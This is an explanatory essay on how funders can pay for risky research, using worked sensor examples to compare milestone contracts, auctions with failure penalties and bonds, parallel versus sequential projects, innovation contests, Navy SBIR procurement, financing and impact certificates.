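A funder should not pay for a milestone when the only evidence for it is the team's word. In Green and Taylor's contract, a report of progress earns the team a fixed amount of time to finish, and in Li's it earns nothing. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* notes that the contracts in other studies of staged projects with a single performer also withhold all pay until the end. These models assume that the team can wait for its money, which a small laboratory often can't.

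A milestone that the funder can verify is much more useful, especially if it shows early whether the project is feasible. Venture capitalists often ask for a prototype for this reason. Suppose a bench test could show whether the strip is feasible. If it is, the team should work until it succeeds, which is worth £667,000 on average after costs. If it isn't, nobody spends anything more. The project is therefore worth £333,000 before the test, compared with £70,000 if there is no test, so the charity would gain from the test if it cost less than £263,000.

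After a pass, the chance of success is 30% in every period, and a fee of £333,000 is enough to keep the team working. The charity can write that lower fee into the contract if it runs the test itself, but if the team runs the test and can withhold the result, the lower fee gives the team a reason to hide a pass.

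## Which bidder should get a risky contract?

A funder with several applicants could pay more than one team at once, but if it wants only one, it has to choose before anyone has done the work. When the work may fail, the obvious method of auctioning the contract to the team that bids the lowest success fee can pick the wrong team.

Suppose a working sensor is worth £10m to the charity, and two teams want the contract.

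| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | £1m | £4.8m |
| Chance of success | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Critical value (cost divided by chance) | £5m | £6m |
| Expected surplus (chance × £10m, less cost) | £1m | £3.2m |

B would create more than three times as much value as A on average, but A can accept a fee of £5m, while B needs at least £6m. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins and is promised the fee that the runner-up asked for. A therefore wins and collects £6m if it succeeds. The charity has a 0.2 probability of gaining £4m, so it gains £0.8m on average. If it had promised the same £6m to B, it would have gained £3.2m on average.

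### What a team will admit about itself

Bollini and colleagues show that asking each team for its chance of success as well as its fee helps the charity little when the contract pays only for success. With a fee of *F*, a team gains *pF* − *c* on average, which equals *p*(*F* − *v*), where *v* is its critical value. If the team has a chance *x* of winning the contract, its average gain is *xp*(*F* − *v*). The probability *p* multiplies the gain from every offer by the same amount, so it can't change which offer the team prefers. Teams with the same critical value therefore make the same choices, even if their chances of success differ.

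A team's chance of winning also can't rise with its critical value. Suppose a team might have a critical value of £5m or £6m, and only the team knows which. Write *x*₅ and *x*₆ for its chance of winning after each claim, and *b*₅ and *b*₆ for that chance multiplied by the fee. The team will be honest in both cases only if

*b*₅ − 5*x*₅ ≥ *b*₆ − 5*x*₆ and *b*₆ − 6*x*₆ ≥ *b*₅ − 6*x*₅.

Adding the two conditions gives *x*₅ ≥ *x*₆. If the higher claim improved the team's chance of winning, a team with the lower critical value would make that claim too.

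This matters most when the funder can't tell its applicants apart. Suppose two teams apply, and each is equally likely to be like A or like B. Under the best mechanism, the funder gives a score to each kind of team:

score = *p*(*V* − *v*) − (*v* − *v*′) × *S* / *q*.

Here *V* is the value of the result, *v*′ is the next lower critical value, and *q* is the probability that the applicant is of this kind. *S* is the sum of each kind's probability times its chance of success, taken over all kinds with lower critical values. The first term is the funder's average profit if it pays only the critical value. The second is the extra pay that teams with lower critical values could then demand.

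A team like A scores £1m. A team like B scores £3.2m minus £0.2m, or £3m. The £0.2m is subtracted because paying teams like B a £6m fee means also paying £6m, instead of £5m, to teams like A, which are equally common. If scores fell as the critical value rose, the charity would hire the team with the highest positive score. Here they rise, so choosing by score would invite false claims. The charity has to replace both scores with their average, £2m. Economists call this ironing.

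Both applicants then have the same score, whatever they say. The charity's best option is to pick one by a fixed rule, such as the first to apply, and offer it £6m. This earns the charity £2m on average. The second-price auction would earn it £1.45m, so in this case competition on the fee leaves the charity worse off than no competition.

A charity that could see each team's cost and chance of success would earn £2.65m, so private information costs it about a quarter of its profit. The loss can be much larger. With *N* bidders, each of which could be any of *K* kinds, Bollini and colleagues prove that the best mechanism earns at least 1/(*NK*) of the profit available to a funder who sees everything. The funder can earn that much by choosing one bidder and one fee in advance. With ten bidders and ten kinds, though, the guarantee is only 1%, and Bollini and colleagues construct a case in which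 no mechanism earns more than 8%. Most teams in that case have no costs but hardly ever succeed, while a few are certain to succeed at a cost between half the result's value and nearly all of it.

When a funder has several projects to assign, there may be no best mechanism. Suppose the funder wants two results, each worth £10m, and 99% of teams are specialists. A specialist is certain to deliver the first result for £2.5m but can't deliver the second. The other teams are generalists, which have a 10% chance of delivering either result and would spend £100,000 attempting the first or £2m attempting the second. A generalist that poses as a specialist and wins the first contract at a £2.5m fee gains £150,000 on average.

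The funder can get generalists to bid honestly by offering them a small chance of a very large fee for the second result, a fee no specialist could earn. If the chance is 1%, the fee has to be £170m and the funder loses £160,000 on average. If it is 0.1%, the fee has to be £1.52bn and the average loss is £151,000. Lowering the chance and raising the fee further would bring the loss closer to £150,000, but never quite to it. For a fixed number of bidders, Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to this limit as the funder likes, but few teams would believe a funder who promised £1.5bn for a £10m result.

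### Charging the winner for failure

A contract can separate A from B by making the team pay if it fails. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2002) studies tasks that a team may fail despite full effort, where only the team knows its cost and its chance of failure. Each team reports both, and the funder hires the one with the highest expected surplus. If the winner succeeds, it receives the value of the result minus the best rival's expected surplus. If it fails, it pays the funder the amount of that surplus.

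In the example, the best rival to B is A, with a surplus of £1m. B therefore receives £9m if it succeeds and pays £1m if it fails. Its average gain after costs is

0.8 × £9m − 0.2 × £1m − £4.8m = £2.2m.

The charity gains exactly £1m whether the project succeeds or fails, because it gets either a £10m sensor for £9m or £1m in cash. A has no reason to exaggerate. If it won by pretending to be better than B, it would receive £6.8m for success and pay £3.2m for failure, losing £2.2m on average.

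In effect, the charity sells the project for £1m to the team that values it most, then buys the sensor for its full value. B bears all the costs and keeps all the gains from its own work, so it also has a full incentive to make the effort. The charity doesn't need to know anything about the teams beforehand, but it needs a credible rival to B. Without A, B would receive the full £10m for success and pay nothing for failure, so the charity would gain nothing.

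This scheme fails under limited liability, when payments can never be negative. Porter and colleagues note that if the work also costs nothing, every team will then claim to be certain of success. In the example, if failure pays nothing, B needs at least £6m for success, and A would gain £200,000 on average from the same contract. Paying something for failure makes the problem worse, because A fails more often. The charity could pay A £200,000 to stay away, but then anyone could apply just to collect the money.

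The sums at risk can also be large. In an example from the paper, the winner receives 100 for success and pays 110 for failure, although its costs are only 60.

The scheme extends to several separate projects, but not to projects that are valuable only together. Suppose the £10m sensor needs one team to build the detection chemistry and another to build the casing. Each team can claim nearly the whole £10m because there is no sensor without it, so the charity pays about twice what the sensor is worth. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can always pick the efficient teams, keep them honest and willing to take part, and protect the funder from a loss. The same is true when one task can't begin until another has succeeded.

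### Bidding a share of the proceeds

In some auctions, bidders offer a share of what they later earn. Oil companies bid royalty rates for drilling leases, and lawyers bid contingency fees for class-action lawsuits in a similar way. *Bidding with Securities* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2005) shows how this can benefit the seller, using an example based on Robert Hansen's 1985 work. Alice and Bob both want a project that needs a $1m investment. Alice expects it to earn $4m, and Bob expects $3m. In a second-price cash auction, Alice wins and pays Bob's bid of $2m. If they bid shares of revenue instead, Alice can offer three-quarters and Bob two-thirds. Alice wins again and gives up two-thirds of her expected $4m, or about $2.67m.

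The seller gains because the same share costs a strong bidder more than a weak one. DeMarzo and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the seller earns more when the payment it receives rises more steeply with the project's value. In their numerical example, a perfectly informed seller could earn 80 on average. A cash auction earns 50, a share auction about 59, and an auction of call options, which give the seller all of the project's value above a threshold, about 75.

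These results assume that every bidder has to invest the same amount. Che and Kim's comment, also titled *Bidding with Securities*, assumes instead that higher returns need higher investment, and this reverses the ranking. B differs from A in this way. A can offer the charity half of the sensor's £10m value and still cover its costs on average. B can offer only 40%, so A wins.

This is equivalent to the lowest-fee auction, since giving up half of £10m leaves A with a £5m fee. Bids in debt or call options are also equivalent here, because the sensor either works or doesn't, and a failed project leaves nothing to divide. In a cash auction for the right to do the project, B would bid up to £3.2m and A up to £1m, so B would win and pay £1m, as under the scheme that Porter and colleagues propose.

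More generally, a share auction favours the bidder with the most surplus per pound of investment. B needs £1.50 of investment for each £1 of surplus, while A needs only £1. The same problem could arise when lawyers compete on their percentage, because a firm that plans to spend more hours on the case needs a higher percentage.

A high bid can also leave the winner with too little reason to work. DeMarzo and colleagues mention US oil leases on which companies bid such high royalties that they left the fields undeveloped, and the government received almost nothing.

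If the seller sets no format and takes the offer it likes best, strong bidders will pay in cash as far as they can. Cash is their cheapest way to prove their strength, because its value doesn't depend on who offers it. DeMarzo and colleagues count this against informal negotiation, which brings in the least revenue in their model. But when costs differ as much as they do between A and B, a team's willingness to put down cash may be the evidence the funder needs.

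### Hiring someone to make a forecast

Sometimes the funder wants an estimate of a probability rather than a product. For example, the charity might want to know how likely a design is to work before it builds a factory. In *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, Braverman and Oshri (2018) study how to hire experts to make such estimates when the funder doesn't know what tests each expert can run or what the tests cost.

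Suppose the factory would earn £1m if the design works and lose £1m if it doesn't, and both outcomes are equally likely. One expert has a perfect test that costs £200,000. It would prevent a bad investment half the time and allow a good one the other half, so it is worth £500,000 on average, or £300,000 after costs. A second expert has a test that costs £100,000 and is right 80% of the time, which makes it worth £200,000 after costs.

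The experts bid for a contract from the charity under which the winner receives whatever the factory decision earns and bears any loss. The first expert wins and pays the second's bid, £200,000. If the test favours the design, the charity builds the factory and the expert nets £800,000 before the cost of the test. Otherwise the expert receives nothing and still pays the £200,000. The charity gains £200,000 in both cases, as much as it would gain on average if it employed the second-best expert and could see everything that expert did.

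Braverman and Oshri prove this in general using a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and what then happens. Under their formula, an honest forecast is the most profitable one, and the average payment equals what the forecast is worth to the funder. The funder can also set a minimum bid so that it hires nobody if no expert is good enough for the price.

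Large losses are a problem here too. Braverman and Oshri compare two contracts for an expert who is 90% sure that an event will happen. One pays 1,000 if it happens and costs the expert 8,000 if it doesn't. The other pays 889,000 or costs 8,000,000. Both are worth 100 on average, but few experts could afford to lose the second. Capping the losses would spoil the incentive to be honest, but the funder can instead accept only forecasts that keep every payment within a set limit. This rules out some worthwhile research and lowers what experts will bid.

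### Bonds

A funder can get much of the benefit of a penalty by asking the winner for a bond, a deposit that the winner forfeits if it fails. A bond of *D* raises the lowest fee a team will accept from *c*/*p* to

*F* = *c*/*p* + *D*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

For A, each extra £1 of bond adds £4 to the required fee. For B it adds only 25p.

| What the charity requires or pays | Lowest fee for A | Lowest fee for B | Who wins on the lowest fee |
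|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | £5m | £6m | A |
| Bond of £267,000 | £6.07m | £6.07m | Tie |
| Bond of £500,000 | £7m | £6.13m | B |
| Bond of £1m | £9m | £6.25m | B |
| £500,000 paid to the winner at the start | £2.5m | £5.38m | A |

With a £500,000 bond, B wins the second-price auction at a fee of £7m, and the charity earns £2.5m on average instead of £0.8m. The bond is half the penalty that Porter and colleagues would impose, but the charity has to guess how large to make it. The charity also has to be willing to turn away good teams that can't raise the money, because whether a team posts a bond depends on its wealth as well as its confidence.

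Bidders can also set the penalty themselves. *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization* (Ma, Meir and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem of people who book things and don't use them. One example is an expensive laboratory instrument, shared by four research groups, that was always fully booked but often idle. In the paper's simplest mechanism, each person bids the largest penalty they would accept for not turning up, which is a good sign of how reliable they are. The highest bidder gets the slot, and pays nothing if they use it or the second-highest bid if they don't.

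In one of their examples, an ordinary auction gives the slot to someone who uses it 20% of the time. A version of their mechanism gives it to someone who uses it 80% of the time, raising the total benefit from 30 to 52. That version caps the penalty for leaving the slot unused at the amount other people benefit when it is used. Bidders willing to accept the maximum penalty also bid an upfront payment. Without a cap, penalties can push people to use a slot even when doing so costs them more than everyone gains.

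If the charity fixed the success fee at £6.5m and asked for penalty bids, A would accept a penalty of up to £375,000 and B up to £2m. B would win, owe £375,000 if it failed, and earn the charity about £2.9m on average. The fee has to be about right. At £5.5m, only A would bid. At £10m, a team certain to succeed at a cost of £9m would accept any penalty and beat B, although its surplus is only £1m. The comparison with booking a slot is also imperfect, because someone who has booked can decide whether to turn up, while a research team may fail however hard it tries.

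### Track records and technical thresholds

A track record gives the funder evidence about *p* that doesn't depend on what the team says or can afford. The funder can favour one bidder over another because of what it already knows about them, since the rule that a bidder's chance of winning can't rise with its critical value only limits how the funder uses each bidder's own claims.

Suppose teams like A and teams like B are equally common, and the charity knows how each applicant did on one earlier project of the same difficulty. A success raises the probability that a team is like B from 50% to 80%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. If one applicant succeeded and the other failed, the charity should offer a £6m fee to the one that succeeded, which earns the charity £2.72m on average. The same offer to the other team would earn it £1.28m on average.

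Real records are harder to interpret, because projects differ in difficulty and a team can protect its record by avoiding hard ones. New teams have no record. Braverman and Oshri suggest that a funder that hires the same experts repeatedly could learn from their performance, but leave the analysis to future work.

A technical threshold works for newcomers too. The charity might accept bids only from teams that have already detected bacteria in a prepared sample. Passing is direct evidence about a team's method, and the cost of qualifying can discourage weak bidders that could pass. At a fee of £6.5m, A expects to gain £300,000 from the contract and B £400,000. If qualifying would cost A £350,000 and B £100,000, only B would do it. If it costs every team the same amount, it discourages A but not B only when that amount is between £300,000 and £400,000. If many teams qualify, each has a smaller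 chance of recovering its preparation costs, and B may stay away as well.

### Paying part of the costs

A flat upfront payment has the opposite effect to a bond, because it gives the most help to the team that is least likely to succeed. As the last row of the table shows, paying £500,000 at the start lowers A's required fee by £2.5m and B's by only about £0.6m, even though B has to spend £4.8m. An upfront payment may also attract teams that don't plan to do the work. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that if every permitted bid requires the seller to reimburse the winner's investment, and the seller can't check that the winner made it, then everyone bids the maximum and nobody invests.

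Paying a fixed percentage of audited costs avoids that problem but leaves the ranking unchanged. If the charity covers half of each team's costs, A needs a success fee of £2.5m and B needs £3m. The audit is more useful, because a funder that knows a team's cost, *c*, and its lowest acceptable fee, *c*/*p*, can work out its chance of success, *p*. A cost of £4.8m and a minimum fee of £6m imply a chance of 0.8. The funder would have to allow for teams that inflate their costs or bids once they know how the funder will use the figures.

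Porter and colleagues note that a funder who can verify costs and actions afterwards can scale down the rewards and penalties in their scheme. The charity could reimburse B's £4.8m and then add or subtract a tenth of the profit or loss that B would have made under the full scheme. B would receive £5.22m for success and £4.22m for failure, so it could lose at most £580,000 instead of £5.8m. It would still gain £220,000 on average, and A would still lose by pretending to be better than B. The charity would earn about £3m on average, but it would have to finance most of the research itself and check that the team spent the money on the sensor.

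## How many teams should a funder pay at once?

The charity can pay several teams at once. Suppose a working sensor is worth £10m to it, and each of five teams would spend £1m for a one in five chance of success. If the teams' chances are independent, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance of getting at least one working sensor is about 67%.

Now suppose all five teams rely on the same dye, and there is an even chance that the dye reacts to the bacteria in village wells. If it does, each team has a 0.4 chance of success. If it doesn't, nobody succeeds. Each team still has a 0.2 chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or only 46%.

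| Teams | Chance of a sensor if independent | Average gain after costs | Chance of a sensor with a shared dye | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | £1m | 20% | £1m |
| 2 | 36% | £1.6m | 32% | £1.2m |
| 3 | 49% | £1.88m | 39% | £0.92m |
| 4 | 59% | £1.9m | 44% | £0.35m |
| 5 | 67% | £1.72m | 46% | −£0.39m |

The charity should pay four teams if their chances are independent and two if they all rely on the same dye. If every team relies on that dye, the chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many teams the charity pays. With five teams, the chance would rise from 46% if all used the dye to 59% if two of them instead used a method that depended on a separate, equally likely assumption. A funder should therefore ask every applicant what has to be true for its method to work, and spread its money across methods that depend on different assumptions.

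### Trying in parallel or in turn

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic argument for parallel research while studying US Air Force projects at RAND, a research organisation. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) favours it when the funder wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

His 1961 article gives the example of a fighter aircraft, which Scherer (2011) works through again in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype costs $10m and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50m and 20 months to finish, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which takes another $100m and 50 months. With one prototype, the aircraft costs an average of $90m and takes 58 months. With two built in parallel, the averages fall to $88m and 50.8 months,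 because the Air Force is less likely to be left with only poor designs. If each month of delay costs $1m, the Air Force should build three prototypes.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes in turn and stops at the first good one, the average cost drops to $80.4m, but the aircraft takes 65.7 months. The more valuable the result, the more a funder should pay for speed. If the charity tried the four independent sensor teams in turn, it would spend £2.95m on average instead of £4m for the same 59% chance of success, but it could take four times as long.

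Having teams work in turn also lets the funder learn about an assumption they share. When all the teams rely on the dye, it isn't worth paying a third to work in parallel. But if the first two have failed, a third attempt has a 10.6% chance of success, worth £1.06m, which just covers its cost.

A funder can combine the two approaches. Scherer gives a case in which each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period and, until one succeeds, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 new ones in the periods that follow. When a result is urgent enough, funders start almost every option at once. US authorities initially backed five ways of making material for the atomic bomb and carried four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so an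 early choice of one could easily have been wrong.

### When anyone can enter

A funder that offers a prize instead of paying costs lets the teams decide how many of them compete. If the charity offered the sensor's full £10m value as a prize, and drew lots if several teams succeeded, eight teams could enter and expect to cover their costs. They would have an 83% chance of producing a sensor, but the average gain after costs would be only £0.32m, compared with £1.9m for four teams. The eighth team adds £0.42m of value but expects to win £1.04m, because most of its winnings would otherwise have gone to the other seven. A £7m prize would attract only four teams. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* also concludes, from a general model, that uncertainty justifies some duplication but free entry can produce too much of it.

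If the charity can use every success, it could pay each successful team the same fee. But that fee has to be high enough for the most expensive team it wants. Suppose two teams each have an even chance of a result worth £10m, with costs of £1m and £100,000. Separate fees of £2m and £200,000 would cost the charity £1.1m on average, while a common fee of £2m would cost it £2m. *Anonymous Contracts* shows that this loss can become very large when teams' chances of success differ widely. A common fee does at least make it predictable which teams will take part. If the fee varies with the number of successes, the same offer can lead to several outcomes, some far worse for the charity than others.

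These figures assume that every entrant does the research. Suppose a team can enter a device it already has, which costs nothing and has a 2% chance of meeting the specification. With a £7m prize and three teams, each does slightly better by spending the £1m on research. With ten teams, the prize can't cover research by all of them, so each will do it only if few of the others do. In the equilibrium where all ten behave alike, each has about an 18% chance of doing the research. The chance of getting a sensor is then 42%, compared with 49% with three teams.

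Adding teams to a contest makes each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to invest. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) describes this as the main message of the economic theory of contests, including Curtis Taylor's 1995 model of research tournaments. A contest for the best entry still needs a second team, because a lone entrant would win whatever it submitted. In some models, including one by Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale (2003), the ideal number is exactly two.

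*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects one version of this theory, in which every entrant reduces its effort as more entrants join. Some highly skilled entrants may work harder, because the best of a larger group of rivals is likely to be better.

### What happened in software contests

Boudreau and colleagues tested the theory on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems in 75 minutes. TopCoder divided hundreds of entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20, gave every room the same three problems, and ranked people within their room. Room sizes varied, partly because some people didn't show up after signing up, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, adjusting for entrants' skill ratings. The study covered 645 problems and 9,661 pairings of a room with a problem between 2001 and 2007. Nearly all the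 rooms had 15 to 20 people.

| Effect of one more competitor | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 points | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| Problems from one field of knowledge | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems that combine several fields | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

The average score was about 283, so going from 15 to 20 competitors lowered it by roughly 8%. The best score fell much less, because an exceptional answer is more likely with more competitors. On problems that combined several fields, which had no standard method, this benefit outweighed the loss of effort. The gain of 2.2 points is the sum of two imprecise estimates, so its size is uncertain.

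The comparison between rooms is fairly convincing, but the setting limits what a research funder can conclude from it. Contestants risked 75 minutes of their time, whereas a sensor team risks £1m. A study of rooms with 15 to 20 people also can't show whether two teams are better than five. It does support admitting more teams when nobody knows which method will work.

### Sharing the prize and hiding the results

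Teams in a research contest also learn about each other's results. If a year passes and nobody has announced a success, every team learns that all the others have failed so far, and may give up.

Suppose a paper test strip is worth £3m to the charity, which offers a £980,000 prize. The strip has an even chance of being feasible. If it is, each of two teams has a 50% chance of making it in each of two periods, and each period costs a team £100,000.

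In a public winner-takes-all contest, both teams work in the first period. If neither succeeds, both know it, and the probability that the strip is feasible falls to 0.2. Even a team that continued alone would then have only a 10% chance of the prize, worth £98,000, so both stop. The overall chance of getting a strip is 37.5%.

The charity could instead keep every success secret until the end and then split the prize equally among the teams that succeeded. A team that has failed once doesn't know how its rival has done, so it puts the probability that the strip is feasible at one third. If the rival has succeeded, the strip must be feasible, and the team can still win half the prize. A second attempt is worth about £102,000 to the team, so it keeps working. The overall chance of getting a strip rises to 47%.

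Neither change works alone. If the charity hides successes but pays only the first team, a team that has failed will worry that another has already won the prize. If it shares the prize but announces successes, teams again learn from silence that everyone has failed. Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu (2017) proved a general version of this in *Contests for Experimentation*. Hiding successes doesn't improve a winner-takes-all contest, and sharing the prize doesn't improve a public one, but doing both can produce more innovation.

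Their measure of success, the probability of an innovation for a given prize, leaves out the teams' costs. In the example, the second period costs the teams £150,000 on average, and one team may be trying to make a strip that the other has already made. The extra research is worth about £281,000 if the strip is worth £3m, but only about £94,000 if it is worth £1m. Secrecy also delays the use of any strip made in the first period.

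### Cash or the next contract

Many funders also want someone to manufacture the invention, so they can reward the inventor by favouring them in the contest for the manufacturing contract. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) examines when a buyer should do this and when it should pay the inventor in cash.

In the main model, one firm invests in a design whose value is uncertain. The buyer can verify the design's value but can't see the firm's effort. Several firms, including the inventor, could then make the product, and each knows only its own costs. No firm can be made to take a loss, and the buyer can't pay out more than the design is worth.

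If the buyer could see the manufacturing costs, it would give the work to the cheapest firm and reward a good design with cash. When costs are private, the buyer has to pay the manufacturer more than its costs, because otherwise every firm would exaggerate them. Some firm will receive that profit anyway, so the buyer can use it to reward invention. Slightly favouring the inventor when awarding the manufacturing contract costs the buyer almost nothing, because it changes who wins only when two firms are nearly equally attractive, whereas a cash reward always costs its full amount. The buyer therefore uses the contract as the first reward and adds cash only for the most valuable designs.

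The table adapts an example from the paper. A design is worth up to £10m, and the inventor and one rival each have a manufacturing cost between zero and £10m.

| Value of the design | Highest cost at which the inventor can win | Highest cost at which the rival can win | Cash for the inventor |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2m | £0.74m | £1m | None |
| £7m | £4.6m | £3.5m | None |
| £9.5m | £9.5m | £4.75m | About £2.3m |

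For designs worth less than £5m, the buyer handicaps the inventor, because a poor design suggests little effort. With a £2m design, the inventor has to be at least 26% cheaper than the rival to win the contract. Between £5m and about £9.2m, the buyer favours the inventor but pays no cash. With a £7m design, the inventor can win with a cost up to 32% higher than the rival's. Above £9.2m, it can win with a cost up to twice the rival's, and it also receives cash whether or not it gets the contract. The buyer then keeps nothing on average, but accepts this because the hope of such a reward makes the inventor work harder, and the buyer profits when the design is good but not exceptional.

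With several inventors, the buyer should favour each according to the value of its own design. It should always give all the cash to one firm, the one whose result is the strongest evidence of effort per pound spent, because the money does the most good there. Sharing was useful in the test strip contest because teams learned from one another's failures, which they do not do here. Che and colleagues add that if research results are fairly predictable, the buyer may do best to motivate only one firm.

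Courts often can't verify how valuable a design is. In that case, the buyer should give the inventor a fixed advantage in the bidding whenever the project goes ahead, and never a handicap. The inventor still has a reason to produce a valuable design, because the buyer will go ahead only if the design is worth the price. South Korea does something similar with unsolicited proposals for infrastructure. When the work goes out to tender, the proposer gets a bonus of 5% of the total score, or 10% if the authority adopts the proposal unchanged.

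Che and colleagues warn that favouring the inventor for the next contract may deter other manufacturers from preparing costly bids, and that discretion over contracts creates opportunities for corruption. This kind of reward also works only if the next contract is profitable. A funder that wants only a published proof has no such contract to offer, so it has to pay in cash.

### The Navy's research contests

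The US Navy's Small Business Innovation Research contests reward inventors mainly with follow-on contracts. Bhattacharya (2018) examined 2,773 of these contests from 2000 to 2012 in a draft of *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*.

In Phase I, the Navy pays each of a few firms about $80,000 for a six-month feasibility study. In Phase II, it pays the most promising ones about $1m each for roughly two years of development. Normally, at most one firm gets a Phase III contract, which can exceed $25m, to deliver the product. About three-quarters of the contests began with two or three firms. More than 80% reached Phase II, usually with one firm left, and about 11% of those led to a delivery contract.

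Each additional firm in Phase II was associated with a 7.6 percentage point increase in the chance of a delivery contract, which is large relative to the average chance of 10.5%. But among contests that reached Phase II, each additional firm in Phase I was associated with a slightly lower chance. The Navy did not choose the number of firms at random, so contests with more firms may have differed in other ways.

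Bhattacharya therefore built a model in which firms choose their research spending to maximise profit, and firms with better ideas spend more. In the model, the Navy buys a product only if its value exceeds its cost. The table gives the published estimates from his summary for Microeconomic Insights. Total surplus is the value of the products minus all research and delivery costs.

| Change to the contest | Effect on total surplus |
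|---|---|
| Let firms keep 61% of the surplus instead of about half | +11% |
| Combine Phases I and II | +23% |
| Admit more firms to the later phases | +25% |
| Make firms share Phase I breakthroughs with their rivals | +47% |
| Adopt the most efficient design | Almost +100% |

If the Defense Department considered only its own gains, it would give firms 34% of the surplus and cut competition to about half its current level, because it pays for each extra firm's research but has to share the benefits. Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, concludes that simple changes could capture up to half the possible social gains but would leave the department worse off. A charity faces the same choice if it doesn't count the teams' profits as a benefit.

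The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages, which come from simulations and depend on the model. In the 2018 draft, the firms' share of the surplus was about two-thirds instead of half, which suggests that modelling choices matter a good deal.

### Paying teams to share what they find

The largest gain in the table comes from sharing, but competition discourages sharing because a team that tells its rivals about a breakthrough makes them more likely to win.

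Suppose a sensor needs a new dye and then a reader for it. Two teams can each spend £300,000 on a 40% chance of finding the dye. A team that finds it can then spend £500,000 on a 50% chance of building the reader. The charity offers a £4m prize for the sensor, which is worth £10m. If both teams succeed, a random draw decides who wins the prize.

| Rule about the dye | Chance of a sensor | Charity's average gain |
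|---|---|---|
| Each team keeps its dye secret | 36% | £2.16m |
| Teams must share the dye without pay | 30% | £1.8m |
| The charity pays £300,000 for each dye that a team discloses | 48% | £2.64m |

Compulsory sharing without pay does worse than secrecy, because one team will skip the dye research and wait for the other's result. The £300,000 payment makes it worthwhile for both teams to look for the dye, and it is just enough to compensate a team that finds one for the greater risk of losing the prize. This is a milestone payment conditional on publication, so the charity must be able to verify that the dye works.

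Evidence that an approach has failed can be just as useful to rivals, and a team in a contest has no reason to share it either. The original sensor teams, for example, all depended on a dye with an even chance of working. Without further information, the charity's best plan was to pay two of them, for an average gain of £1.2m. It could instead first pay £100,000 for a conclusive test of the dye and publish the result, then pay three teams if the dye worked and none if it didn't. Its average gain would rise to £2.32m.

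## Who carries the cost until the result arrives?

A team that works for a success fee has to pay salaries and buy equipment long before it earns anything. A grant can create the same problem if the funder reimburses costs only after the team has paid them.

In the earlier example, each of the five independent sensor teams had a 20% chance of success on a £1m grant. If they were paid a success fee instead, each would work harder and have a 30% chance, but only teams with £1m to spare could enter.

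| How the charity pays | Teams taking part | Each team's chance | Chance of at least one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 5 | 20% | 67% |
| Success fee | 2 | 30% | 51% |
| Success fee | 3 | 30% | 66% |
| Success fee | 4 | 30% | 76% |

Here the success fee gives the charity a better chance of a sensor only if at least four of the five teams can finance themselves. Clancy and colleagues warn that the loss of entrants can outweigh the extra effort. The teams without money may also have the best ideas.

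### Ways to finance the work

The charity could pay part of the cost in advance. If it gives a team £600,000, the team has to find only £400,000 and breaks even with a success fee of £2m instead of £5m. The charity still pays £1m on average. But the lower fee is enough only if the charity can check that the money goes into the research. A team that could keep the £600,000 and do nothing would still need a £5m fee to make the work worthwhile, and the charity would then pay £1.6m on average. Clancy and colleagues suggest that the hope of further grants can supply some of the missing incentive.

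Milestone payments also reduce the amount a team must fund itself. Suppose a laboratory prototype costs £300,000 and works half the time. If it works, a field version costs another £700,000 and has a 40% chance of success. With one fee at the end, the team must cover the full £1m before it is paid. If the charity instead pays £600,000 for a working prototype and £1.75m for a sensor that passes its field trial, the team breaks even on average at each stage and needs only £400,000 of its own. It can also show the verified prototype to lenders and investors.

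Governments can lend the money, guarantee a private loan or subsidise the interest. Clancy and colleagues cite a $465m loan through the US Department of Energy that helped Tesla expand production of electric cars. A loan lets the borrower benefit from the government's cheap credit, and having to repay gives it a reason to succeed. Loans suit factories better than projects that will probably fail. A laboratory with no assets can't repay if its sensor fails, so the lender would have to recover its losses from the one project in five that succeeds.

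An outside investor takes that risk openly, for a share of the fee. If the charity offers a fee of £10m in three years and the investor wants 15% a year, the investor will cover the £1m cost for about 76% of the fee. The team risks no money and keeps £2.4m if it succeeds. But because it is spending someone else's money for about a quarter of the reward, the investor has to monitor it as closely as the charity would have monitored a grantee. The arrangement helps most when the investor understands the field better than the charity does.

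### Paying for good work that nobody ordered

Under retroactive funding, the funder promises to reward finished work that proved valuable, without setting a target in advance. Investors can still finance a project if they can guess what the funder will reward.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to organise this in 2014. Anyone who does something useful can issue a certificate for it, then keep it, sell it or divide it into shares. Philanthropists who join the scheme treat owning a certificate as equivalent to having done the work, so they should pay as much for it as they would have paid, with hindsight, to make the work happen. People later called these impact certificates, and a system for trading them an impact market.

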